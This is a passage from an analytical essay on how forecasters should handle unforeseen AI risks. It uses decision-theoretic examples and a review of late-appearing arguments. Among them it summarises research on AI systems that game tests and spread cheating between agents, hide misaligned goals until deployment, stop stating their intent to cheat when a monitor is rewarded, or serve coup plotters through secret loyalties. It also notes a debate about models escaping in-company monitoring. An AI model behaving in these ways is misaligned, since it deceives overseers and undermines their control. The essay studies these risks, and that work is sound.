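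They conjecture this and don't test it with an experiment. The prediction part looks easier now than in 2018, because developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, much of it about right and wrong. Making a system act on its predictions is a separate problem.

The proposal has a more basic limit for forecasters, which is that society may have no norms for a possibility nobody has conceived of. The designers forgot about vases, but everyone else knows about them, so a robot could learn from its community's norms not to break things. It would be harder for the robot to learn whether to accept one more routine task from a government department that has already handed over most of its work, because each step towards a gradual loss of human influence can look acceptable by existing norms.

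### When a bound on τ is enough

Suppose the forecaster is advising a government that wants to regulate AI developers. The government could commit for ten years to licensing any model that passes tests for takeover and misuse. Or it could adopt the same tests but keep the right to change them, which is a residual control right. If it kept that right, companies would invest somewhat less, for fear that the rules might change after they had spent their money. This is the hold-up problem again, with the government in the mine's position.

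She judges that the commitment is worth 10 if one of the outcomes on her list happens and −30 if something else does, because the government would have to go on licensing models that it now knew to be dangerous. The revisable plan is worth 8 and 0. The expected values are

commitment: 10(1 − τ) − 30τ = 10 − 40τ,

revisable plan: 8(1 − τ) + 0 × τ = 8 − 8τ.

They are equal when 2 = 32τ, or τ = 0.0625. Above that, the revisable plan is better. In general, if the commitment is better by g in foreseen cases and worse by l in unforeseen ones, the threshold is g / (g + l).

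She therefore doesn't need to know whether τ is 0.08 or 0.25, since the revisable plan is better either way. She can hold an imprecise credence, a range of probabilities rather than a single number, and still give clear advice if the whole range is on one side of 0.0625. If her range ran from 0.03 to 0.10, the calculation would not determine which plan is better.

With her τ of 0.10, the commitment is worth 6 and the revisable plan 7.2. But if she underestimated the catch-all as the students with the pruned fault tree did, she would set τ at about 0.05. The commitment would then appear to be worth 8 and the revisable plan 7.6, so she would wrongly recommend the commitment. When her estimate is just below the threshold, she should remember that this bias would make it too low.

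The payoffs are also guesses, and the threshold moves with them.

| What changes | Commitment (foreseen, unforeseen) | Revisable plan (foreseen, unforeseen) | Revisable plan wins if τ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, −30 | 8, 0 | 0.0625 |
| Unforeseen outcomes do less damage | 10, −10 | 8, 0 | 0.167 |
| Flexibility costs more | 10, −30 | 7, 0 | 0.091 |
| The government revises in time only half the time | 10, −30 | 8, −15 | 0.118 |

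The −30 is the least well supported of these numbers, because it is an average over outcomes that she has not conceived. She needs only a weaker version of Maskin and Tirole's assumption, since rough limits on the payoff are enough. Some philosophers would reject even this weaker assumption, because they argue that unawareness defeats all comparisons of actions.

Flexibility can also do more harm than it seems to. In Hart and Moore's later theory, people accept the terms of a contract they signed in a competitive market but resent how the other side uses any discretion the contract leaves. In one of Hart's examples, a buyer values a good at 20, and the seller's cost will be either 10 or 16. If they fix the price at 10, they can't trade when the cost is 16. Letting the buyer choose any price from 10 to 16 later means they can always trade, but when the cost is 10 and the buyer pays only 10,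 the seller feels cheated out of 6 and does a worse job.

Suppose this costs the buyer 3. The flexible contract is then worth 7 to him when the seller's cost is low and 4 when it is high, compared with 10 and 0 for the fixed-price contract. The flexible contract is better only if the probability of a high cost is above 3/7 (about 0.43). Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder tested the theory with students. Buyers often chose the fixed price, and it earned them more than the flexible contract. A government that keeps the right to change its tests should likewise expect disputes over how it uses that right, and could reduce them by agreeing in advance on limits to the changes.

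None of this gives the forecaster an estimate of risk. If 80 per cent of the catch-all is catastrophic, her total risk is about 0.24 when τ is 0.07 and 0.50 when τ is 0.50. She would recommend the revisable plan in both cases, but a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe would want to know which risk figure was right.

### Noticing the gap and having the power to act

A revisable plan is worth 0 in unforeseen cases only if someone notices the problem in time and can do something about it. Otherwise it is worth −30, the same as the commitment. With τ at 0.10, the revisable plan is better only if the chance of revising it in time is above 0.6. This condition is hard to meet when influence is lost gradually, because there might not be any single event that prompts people to investigate.

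Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the capacity to put a decision into practice. A regulator that depends on developers for its information may have only formal authority. In the model they cite, by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, supervision can also discourage an agent from finding things out if the agent expects an informed boss to overrule it.

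Investors can act on problems they cannot describe beforehand. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg studied venture capital contracts and found that control often depends on measures of financial performance. For example, if a company's earnings fall below a set level, the investor may gain control of its board. The contract does not have to list what might go wrong, because low earnings trigger the transfer whatever the cause. Forecasters could recommend similar triggers for AI, such as a minimum share of a ministry's automated decisions that its officials can still check and reverse. That could catch a gradual loss of influence even if nobody had foreseen it when writing the rule.

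Some AI safety rules already require developers to look for risks that the rules do not name. In July 2025, the European Commission published one example, a code of practice for general-purpose AI that companies sign voluntarily and can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other large-scale risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using sources such as reports of incidents and near misses. Their tests must include open-ended ones that look for unexpected behaviour.

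The Act also gives the Commission a form of residual control right, the power to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power would be most useful against a danger from one identifiable model. If people lost their influence gradually, through thousands of reasonable decisions to rely on many different systems, there might be no particular model to recall.

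## AI risk arguments that appeared late

Planning for gaps in lists of AI risks is worthwhile only if the lists have gaps. Researchers have published such lists for more than a decade, so forecasters can compare them with arguments and findings that appeared later.

### What the earlier lists contained

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is mostly about one kind of catastrophe, in which an AI system becomes far more capable than people, gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, and uses it to pursue a goal people would not have chosen. Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak and turns on its developers once it is strong enough to win.

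*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) took a narrower subject, accidents, and listed five research problems, illustrated with an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer (side effects), or cover a mess so that it can't see it (reward hacking). It might need more human checking than people have time for (scalable oversight), try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), or use its office habits on a factory floor (distributional shift).

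The paper's introduction mentions privacy, security, fairness, and the economic and military effects of AI, and then sets them aside. The absence of a military coup from its five problems therefore doesn't show that nobody had thought of one. Only some omissions reflect unawareness, because a list can also leave out a risk that is outside its scope.

*The main sources of AI risk?* (Dai and Kokotajlo, 2019) is the list closest to the forecaster's own. Wei Dai posted it on 21 March 2019 with 26 entries, after a couple of hours' work, and asked readers what was missing. Dai wanted the list to be complete enough that if none of its entries happened, most of the existential risk from AI would be gone, as far as anyone could tell. Daniel Kokotajlo joined as co-author, and the two added four entries in June 2019, three in 2020 and two in August 2021, bringing the total to 35.

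A commenter on *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis, "something we haven't thought of". The list does not include it and gained no entries after August 2021. Kokotajlo had hoped to turn the list into a thorough encyclopedia but admitted making only an edit or two. The list probably stopped growing because nobody was maintaining it, so the date of its last entry is weak evidence of when people stopped having new ideas.

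### Goals that training did not specify

In machine learning, a training algorithm searches for a version of a model that scores well on an objective the programmers have chosen. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens if the resulting model also searches, looking through its possible plans for those that best serve some goal. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimizer. The programmers do not choose the model's goal, and training favours any goal that produces high scores in the situations the model meets during training.

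"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a system that learns to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same score, so more training in these mazes cannot separate the two goals. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the system might navigate as well as before but pursue the wrong goal, going to the red objects instead of the doors.

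Hubinger and colleagues called the gap between the training objective and the model's goal the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem is the gap between the training objective and what the programmers want. The most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a model understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to a different goal. Such a model might behave well only while people are testing it, and this possibility made the forecaster reinterpret her safety tests.

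"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) listed five problems, and mesa-optimization was not among them. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by cause: the designers chose a bad objective, they could not check the objective often enough, or they chose a good objective but the system learned from too little data or poor data. In the third case, they assumed that the system would behave correctly if its beliefs were perfect. But a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that pursues an objective of its own, could do harm even with a good training objective and accurate beliefs. The closest of the five problems is distributional shift, which covers a model whose learned goal leads it astray when conditions differ from training, but not a model that deliberately behaves well in training while holding a different goal.

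"Risks from Learned Optimization" gave the first full statement of the argument in June 2019, but researchers had already been discussing "optimization daemons", a term Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace because it made the models sound too human. Dai's original entries, published three months before the paper, also included "inner optimizers". Bostrom had described the same outward behaviour in 2014 as the treacherous turn. The paper mainly added an account of how ordinary training could produce that behaviour.

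For the forecaster, the argument about mesa-optimizers is a refinement, because it splits "takeover by a single misaligned system" according to how the system became misaligned. In Karni and Vierø's scheme it is a new link, because people already knew of the act (training on a well-chosen objective) and the consequence (a misaligned system). Hubinger and colleagues supported the link with arguments and analogies but no experiments, and they acknowledged that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers were "very poorly understood".

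### Losing influence without a takeover

Christiano (2019) says in *What failure looks like* that failure will probably not match the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. In the first of the post's two stories, machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure but not at reaching those they can't. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime, or by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. As AI systems get better at improving such figures, the figures become worse measures of what people care about. People fix the measures for a while, but eventually the fixes become too complicated for them and have to be automated too. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong.

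In the second story, training also produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well as long as doing so is the best way to gain influence. Then a war or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures, and these systems stop cooperating.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks, whereas Christiano's stories depend on AI systems failing to do so. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the US economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of its income for over a century. If AI systems do the work, people earn less in wages and have less power as consumers. A state that relies on taxes from AI companies needs its citizens'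 goodwill less, and if it also has automated police, it has less to fear from their protests.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would struggle to stop the process even if they noticed it, because any company or country that holds back loses ground to those that do not, and because a remedy in one area can weaken people's position in another. If the government supports everyone who has lost a job, for example, citizens depend on the state while the state no longer depends on their taxes. Each step of the argument is plausible, but it rests on historical comparisons, such as oil-rich states that neglect their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely the whole sequence is. They quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a further 50 per cent probability to humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that ends in extinction.

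This argument's first appearance is hard to date. Christiano's post came out on 17 March 2019, four days before Dai's list, which included a "gradual loss of influence" that would occur because humans and the AIs on their side could not compete. Christiano said that none of the concerns in the post were new. Kulveit and colleagues trace part of the idea to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom described evolutionary pressure slowly eroding human potential or values, and to a passage in *Superintelligence* about an economy that keeps growing after it has eliminated conscious beings. In 2023 Critch and Stuart Russell described automated companies that trade mainly with one another and no longer have a reason to protect people.

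Other papers still treat the argument as recent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives gradual loss of control its own category, 23 years after Bostrom's paper. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) calls these scenarios "a new class" and criticises their account of the mechanism.

The forecaster's colleague described this scenario to her, and she could treat it as both an expansion and a new consequence. If she listed acts in more detail, such as letting AI systems run ministries and companies, the scenario would be a new link between those acts and an outcome she had already thought of, the permanent loss of human control.

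### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that coup leaders need soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse to take part. AI systems that can do these jobs would remove that obstacle.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state or the head of an AI company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone could secretly train models to be loyal to them, and the army and the government could later adopt those models. Or a few people could have sole access to the systems that are best at planning, developing weapons and hacking. The argument does not require a misaligned AI, since each system may be doing just what its controller wants.

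*Superintelligence* had considered what the developers of the first superintelligent system might do with their advantage. None of Dai's original 26 entries mentioned anything like a coup. In June 2019 Dai added an entry on power concentrating among the people who oversee AI and, at a reader's suggestion, another on control of AI by a group with a narrow range of values. But this kind of misuse still received little attention. When Kulveit and colleagues summarised the misuse debate in January 2025, three months before the report on coups, their examples were cyberattacks and biological weapons.

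The forecaster would probably treat a coup as a refinement of "catastrophic human misuse". A secret loyalty is harder to classify as takeover or misuse, because a model that hides its real loyalty from its users looks misaligned to everyone except the person who trained it. Here too, the discovery is a link between using AI in government and a consequence that people have known about for thousands of years.

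### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without disclosing the security flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

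In a control experiment, a model was trained on equally flawed code, but the user in each example had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone can't explain the result. Most likely, the misaligned model had learned something general from examples of an assistant harming users without telling them. The 20 per cent figure covers only what the model said in response to selected questions, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model would behave harmfully in ordinary use.

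There had been partial warnings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) notes that by 2024 researchers had found that a tendency to cheat on some tasks can spread to unrelated ones. Even so, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reports that experts surveyed before the emergent misalignment result was published had not expected it.

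None of the three lists includes this mechanism, though Dai's entry on "incorrectly learned goals" is broad enough to cover it. For the forecaster, it is another refinement of the takeover hypothesis. The kind of discovery it represents depends on which list it is compared with. Relative to the lists of 2019 to 2021, the new part is the link between retraining a language model on a narrow task and broad misalignment. The retraining itself would also be new relative to a list from 2014, when there were no general-purpose language models to retrain.

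### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid's November 2026 study consists of 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail that test. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any problem they could not complete as specified. An agent that made its code pass the faulty test was cheating.

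Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Some agents worked alone, while others could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, usually with a label showing whether it had been accepted.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
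| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little, but the effect of an accepted cheat is far too large to dismiss. It also appeared in the other OpenAI models, though not in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid considers two explanations, and the experiments support both. The label may act as permission, and the cheat may show agents a method that works. When Vaid changed only the label, agents copied an accepted cheat much more often than a rejected one, which suggests that they treated the label as permission. But many agents still copied cheats marked as rejected, which suggests that seeing working code was enough for them.

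In one experiment, cheating carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so most of the effect disappeared.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the previous work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. On another, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat, so how far cheating spread depended heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

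The 2016 list of five problems already included reward hacking, but only as something a single robot might do. Dai's June 2019 additions included the difficulty of aligning many AIs with many people at once. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reported that small models trained to reward-hack could spread the behavior to stronger models through shared code, memory and plans. Vaid's study, a month later, showed that models without such training could also start and spread it.

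Something similar had happened outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour spreading through a swarm of OpenAI agents via a message board. It cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may not have caused most of the bad behaviour. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decided what each agent saw.

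The study is about cheating on programming tests, which is far from a catastrophe. It matters to the forecaster because the safety tests behind her credences may have examined one agent at a time. Letting agents build on one another's work is a new act that her earlier lists did not include. A catastrophe caused by a swarm of agents is a refinement of her outcomes if "takeover" includes a takeover by many agents, but an expansion if she meant "single" literally in "a single misaligned system".

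| Argument | Clear statement | An earlier trace | Effect on the forecaster's list | Kind of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned goals | June 2019 | "Optimization daemons"; treacherous turn, 2014 | Refinement | Link |
| Loss of influence without a takeover | March 2019, extended in January 2025 | Bostrom, 2002 | Expansion, if "good outcome" excluded it | Consequence, or link if acts are listed in detail |
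| AI-enabled coups | April 2025 | Additions to Dai's list, June 2019 | Refinement | Link |
| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | Studies of cheating across tasks, 2024 | Refinement | Link, or act compared with 2014 |
| Cheating that spreads between agents | October and November 2026 | Dai's entry on many AIs, June 2019 | Refinement, or expansion if "single" is literal | Act |

### Arguments that lost weight

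Some older arguments became less convincing over the same period. Tom Adamczewski's *A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk* (2019) describes *Superintelligence* as arguing that the danger comes from misaligned AI, that AI capabilities will jump suddenly, and that an existential catastrophe is therefore likely. By 2019 Christiano and others had dropped the assumption of a sudden jump but still worried about misalignment. Other people had moved on to risks that do not depend on misalignment, such as misuse, war between great powers, and competition that erodes human values. Adamczewski found it hard to tell which of these arguments motivated the people working on AI risk.

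Ben Garfinkel raised related doubts in a 2020 interview with the *80,000 Hours* podcast. In the classic arguments, developers typically create a very capable system first and discover its goals afterwards. Garfinkel argued that in practice, developers improve capabilities and goals together. If a cleaning robot wrecks the furniture, its makers have to correct its goals before they can sell it. This is a good reason to expect many failures to show up early. It applies less well to learned goals of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe, because a system that has learned to head for red objects instead of doors appears to work perfectly as long as all the doors are red.

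When people keep a conclusion but change their reasons for it, the conclusion may have several independent supports, or they may simply be attached to it. The forecaster can guard against attachment by recording the probability she subtracts as well as what she adds. Suppose she gives takeover a probability of 0.12, of which 0.08 depends on a sudden jump in capabilities. If Adamczewski and Garfinkel persuade her to halve that part, takeover falls to 0.08. If she then gives 0.04 to the gradual loss of influence, her total risk is still 0.20. Her list of catastrophes has grown from two to three, so someone who looked only at the list might assume that her total had grown too.

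However, forecasters should not treat the hypothesis of a sudden jump in AI progress as refuted. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a post about developments its author had failed to foresee, points out that gradual progress up to some stage does not guarantee gradual progress afterwards.

The same post gives an example of an argument that became less relevant without making AI look safer. Much early discussion of AI risk was about whether a superhuman system could escape from a sealed computer and reach the internet. Companies then connected their models to the internet themselves because customers wanted this.

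Some arguments are also harder to discredit than others. Suppose ten new arguments appear, only five can be checked, and four of those five turn out to be mistaken. Six arguments remain, and five of them could not be checked. Arguments may therefore survive as much because they are hard to analyse as because they are strong.

### Reassuring possibilities that also came late

All nine additions to Dai's list are risks, but people also failed to foresee some good news. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* recounts its author's failure to predict that the release of ChatGPT would make the public and politicians take AI risk seriously, which made it much easier to ask for safety policies. The author had made the same mistake about Covid, underestimating how far people would avoid crowded places without a lockdown. A commenter called this kind of error "sleepwalk bias", the habit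 of imagining that people will carry on as normal while a danger grows.

Another commenter argued that the first AI systems slightly smarter than humans would be fairly safe, since they would have no bodies and people could unplug them. Researchers, on this view, could then test very capable systems extensively before facing more dangerous ones. Others replied that such a system might persuade people to act for it, or escape monitoring inside the company that built it and interfere with the training of its successor. The two sides disagreed about how well people can monitor these systems, and neither could settle that question by argument.

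The lists of 2014 and 2016 also omitted a reassuring possibility, that people could monitor a model by reading what it writes while it works through a problem. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor detected cheating this way. But when the researchers rewarded models for satisfying the monitor, models under strong pressure kept cheating and stopped writing down that they intended to.

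Some of the alarming findings also gave reasons for hope. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI takeover for many years, admitted that he had not predicted emergent misalignment and called it possibly the best AI news of the year so far. If training a model to do one bad thing makes it worse in general, training it to do good things may make it better in general. In Vaid's experiments, warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating if they came before a cheat had been accepted. With one cheater among six teammates and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that to 12, and two reduced it to 2. But after a cheat had been accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

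A forecaster who updates only on newly conceived catastrophes will miss discoveries like these, although they can lower her total risk.

### Hindsight and the choice of description

The dates in the record are less certain than they look. Once Kulveit and colleagues had set out their argument, it was easy to find earlier sentences that resembled it, but a reader in March 2019 didn't have that argument as a guide. The gradual loss of influence was one of 26 entries in Dai's list, along with extortion between AIs, errors in moral philosophy and computing power becoming too cheap. The list gave no probabilities, and nothing in it indicated that other researchers would later develop this entry at length.

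The opposite mistake is to call an idea new because one has not read the earlier work on it. The post on missed features said that, to its author's knowledge, nobody had predicted that companies would release ever more capable AI for profit, making the question of escape irrelevant. A commenter replied that Sotala and Yampolskiy had discussed the financial incentive in 2015, and that Sotala had covered it again in 2018 with a diagram. Another reader jokingly complained that the diagram was in chapter 22 of a book they had bought and never finished. Some hypotheses missing from a forecaster's list can therefore be found by searching the existing literature.

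The dates also depend on which sources are counted. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many of their claims bold but poorly supported. It also notes that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. A record limited to peer-reviewed work would leave out both Christiano's post and Dai's list, so the argument that humans could lose influence without a takeover would seem to have appeared years later than it did.

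How many of the five arguments were new depends mostly on how finely one describes them. Only the gradual loss of influence, and perhaps a catastrophe caused by a swarm, clearly falls outside the forecaster's three outcomes. Dai's 35 entries, as they stood in August 2021, already included learned goals, the loss of influence and the concentration of power, but covered the other two arguments only if broad entries were stretched. All five were new to the lists of 2014 and 2016 when compared by the mechanisms that the later papers describe. Even a technical definition can be read broadly or narrowly. In *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, Garfinkel observes that if "goal" has a broad meaning, mesa-optimizers become a much more ordinary category than Hubinger and colleagues seem to have had in mind.

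The five arguments are not a random sample either. Researchers took them seriously enough to develop them, and the record omits arguments that people proposed and forgot. Forecasters can use it to show that well-informed lists missed things that later seemed important, but not to estimate how often this happens.

Predictions written down before a result is known are better evidence of what people had conceived. The survey about emergent misalignment is the clearest case among the five, because the experts answered before they could convince themselves that they had expected the result. Vaid recorded a predicted range for every hypothesis before running each experiment, so at least one person had thought of those possibilities beforehand. The forecaster could similarly date her list, define each outcome in a sentence or two, and ask a colleague to judge whether a later argument fits the definitions.

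## Testing the three approaches on the record

Each approach commits a forecaster to a particular response when a new scenario appears, so we can write the responses down first, then see how they would have worked for three of the arguments that came late.

| Approach | If the scenario adds an outcome | If it splits a listed outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse Bayesianism | Lower every old credence by the same factor, keeping the ratios | Keep the old credences and divide one of them |
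| Catch-all hypothesis | Take the new credence out of τ, leave the old ones alone, and decide whether to refill τ | Take nothing out of τ |
| Incomplete contract | Ask whether the plan can still change, who can change it, and whether they would notice in time | Ask the same questions |

The forecaster runs each test with and without a reserve. Without one, her total risk is 0.20. With τ at 0.10 and half of the catch-all treated as catastrophic, it is 0.23.

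She is still advising the government on licensing AI models. As before, committing to the present tests is worth 10 in foreseen cases and −30 in unforeseen ones, and the revisable plan is worth 8 and 0 respectively.

The tests can show whether an approach gives the forecaster a definite answer, and whether that answer makes sense given what she knew. They can't show whether it makes forecasts more accurate, because these numbers are invented and none of the catastrophes has happened.

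### Learned optimisation

The argument that training can produce a model with its own goals merely splits "takeover" into finer possibilities. Under both rules about probabilities, she therefore changes nothing, and her total stays at 0.20 without a reserve or 0.23 with one.

That is bad advice, because her total rose from 0.20 to 0.37 when she reread her safety tests with such a model in mind, and the ratio rule captures none of that change.

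The reserve doesn't help either. To redo the calculation with a catch-all, she has to say how probable the good test results were if "something else" was going on. Suppose she had said 0.5. If she keeps that figure, τ falls from 0.10 to 0.08, because the results now fit takeover and misuse better than before. If she raises it to 0.75, because unlisted outcomes might also involve models that hide their goals, τ rises to 0.12. Her total is about 0.38 in both cases, so her choice of figure matters little here. The error comes from using the reserve to handle an argument that was about her evidence.

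The incomplete-contract approach does better. After rereading the tests, the forecaster assigns a credence of 0.24 to a takeover in which a model of this kind has passed them. A government that has committed itself will keep licensing such models. Even with nothing in reserve, the commitment is worth 10 − 40 × 0.24 = 0.4, and the revisable plan is worth 8 − 8 × 0.24 = 6.1.

An unlisted route to a listed outcome can therefore upset a plan as badly as an unlisted outcome. The probability that something will upset the plan is larger than τ, so a forecaster who compares only τ with the threshold of 0.0625 will understate the case for flexibility.

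The revisable plan is this valuable only if officials act in time, and if a model passes every test, they have no failure to react to. In 2019 they would have had to change the tests based on an argument without experimental support.

### Gradual disempowerment

Suppose the forecaster gives the gradual loss of human influence a credence of 0.06. Her new total depends on what her old categories covered.

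| What the scenario was before | Total risk without a reserve | Total risk with a reserve |
|---|---|---|
| A new outcome | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Part of the two listed catastrophes | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Part of the "good outcome" | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The totals differ by 0.06 from row to row but by only 0.01 to 0.03 between the columns. What she meant by "catastrophe" and "good outcome" therefore matters more than which approach she uses, and she can't work out what she meant from either approach.

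If the scenario really was new, the reserve helped somewhat, because her total moved from 0.23 to 0.26 instead of from 0.20 to 0.25. A reserve of this size would not have helped her if she had adopted Andrew Critch's figure of 50 per cent. Giving the new scenario 0.50 would use up the whole reserve and take the remaining 0.40 from her old credences. Her total would then be 0.60, the same as if she had never had a reserve.

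A government can make plans without settling what the old categories covered, but it needs to know whether people could take their influence back. Slow change makes that doubtful. If officials have a 0.3 chance of noticing in time, the revisable plan is worth 7.2 − 0.1 × 0.7 × 30 = 5.1, while the commitment is worth 6. If a trigger, such as a minimum share of decisions that officials can still reverse, raised that chance to 0.8, the revisable plan would be worth 6.6. In this case, the revisable plan is better than the commitment only if the government also sets up the trigger.

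### Emergent misalignment

Researchers found that training a model to write insecure code can misalign it in general, which was a new link between known things. Karni and Vierø's rule for new links assigns a total probability of δ to the states that the forecaster had thought impossible and preserves the ratios between the old states' probabilities.

Suppose she had given no credence to the idea that narrow retraining could have such broad effects, and gives it 0.9 after reading the experiments, so δ is 0.9. The old states share the remaining 0.1, and the part of "takeover" that lies among them gets 0.012. The rule doesn't determine how much of the other 0.9 goes to takeover, so her total credence in takeover could be anything from 0.012 to 0.912. She has kept her old ratios only among the old states, and she now thinks the actual state is probably not one of them.

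Act independence would fill the gap by returning the probability of takeover to 0.12. But it assumes that the spread of misalignment has no bearing on takeover, and she wants to find out whether it does.

She has to decide what the finding means, and researchers have drawn different lessons from the same experiments. If it means that developers can misalign a model by accident more easily than she thought, she might put the probability of takeover at 0.14 given that the effect is real, for a total of about 0.22. If it means that misaligned models reveal their misalignment and that the effects of good training generalize too, she might put it at 0.10, for a total of about 0.18.

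Her catch-all covers outcomes, so a surprise about a mechanism doesn't change its probability. Yet experts had failed to predict the result, which suggests that they understood training less well than they thought. She could account for this by reserving part of the 0.12 she gives "takeover", say 0.03, for routes nobody has described.

The researchers retrained the model on only 6,000 examples, so a licence that exempted small changes to an approved model would have allowed this change. The government should therefore require new tests after any retraining. Unlike a model that hides its goals, this one gave alarming answers to ordinary questions, so officials would have had something to react to.

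| Case | Reverse Bayesianism | Catch-all hypothesis | Incomplete contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimisation | Misleads: leaves total risk at 0.20 instead of 0.37 | Misleads: leaves it at 0.23 instead of 0.38 | Usable: keep the right to change the tests |
| Gradual disempowerment | Usable once she knows what her categories covered | Usable on the same condition, if the reserve is big enough | Usable with a trigger |
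| Emergent misalignment | Nearly silent: allows takeover from 0.01 to 0.91 | Silent unless she keeps a reserve for mechanisms | Usable: test again after any retraining |

The incomplete-contract approach performs best partly because its task was less demanding. Its task was to choose between two plans, and it did not produce a figure for total risk in any of the three cases.

### The AI Impacts surveys

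Published estimates offer a different kind of test. If new scenarios were mostly expansions, and forecasters had reserved no probability for them, their total risk estimates should have risen as the list of scenarios grew.

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a project that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. It asks them to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100 per cent probability among five kinds of long-run outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 5 per cent in 2016, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the later results, and the results of two questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment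 of the human species".

| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | median 5%, mean 14% (559 people) | median 5%, mean 9% (2,704 people) |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |

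The median didn't move between 2016 and 2022, a period in which researchers published the argument about learned optimisation and Christiano's account of losing influence without a takeover. Between 2022 and 2023 the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent, although respondents came to expect human-level machines 13 to 48 years sooner, depending on the wording. The sample also changed, because AI Impacts invited authors at six venues instead of two.

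The last two rows of the table are inconsistent with each other. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be the more probable of the two. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so the difference probably comes from the wording, as with other descriptions that name a cause. The difference is larger than any change in the medians over time.

A respondent who put the risk at 5 per cent in 2016, and then learned of three possible catastrophes outside everything she had considered, would have risen to 10.6 per cent if she gave each one 2 per cent. If she gave each one half a per cent, her total would have risen only to 6.4 per cent, which she might well have rounded back to 5. The surveys are therefore evidence that new hypotheses did not add much to the typical respondent's estimate, but they could not have detected a small increase.

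AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists those results as "coming soon".

### Newer panels, audiences and language models

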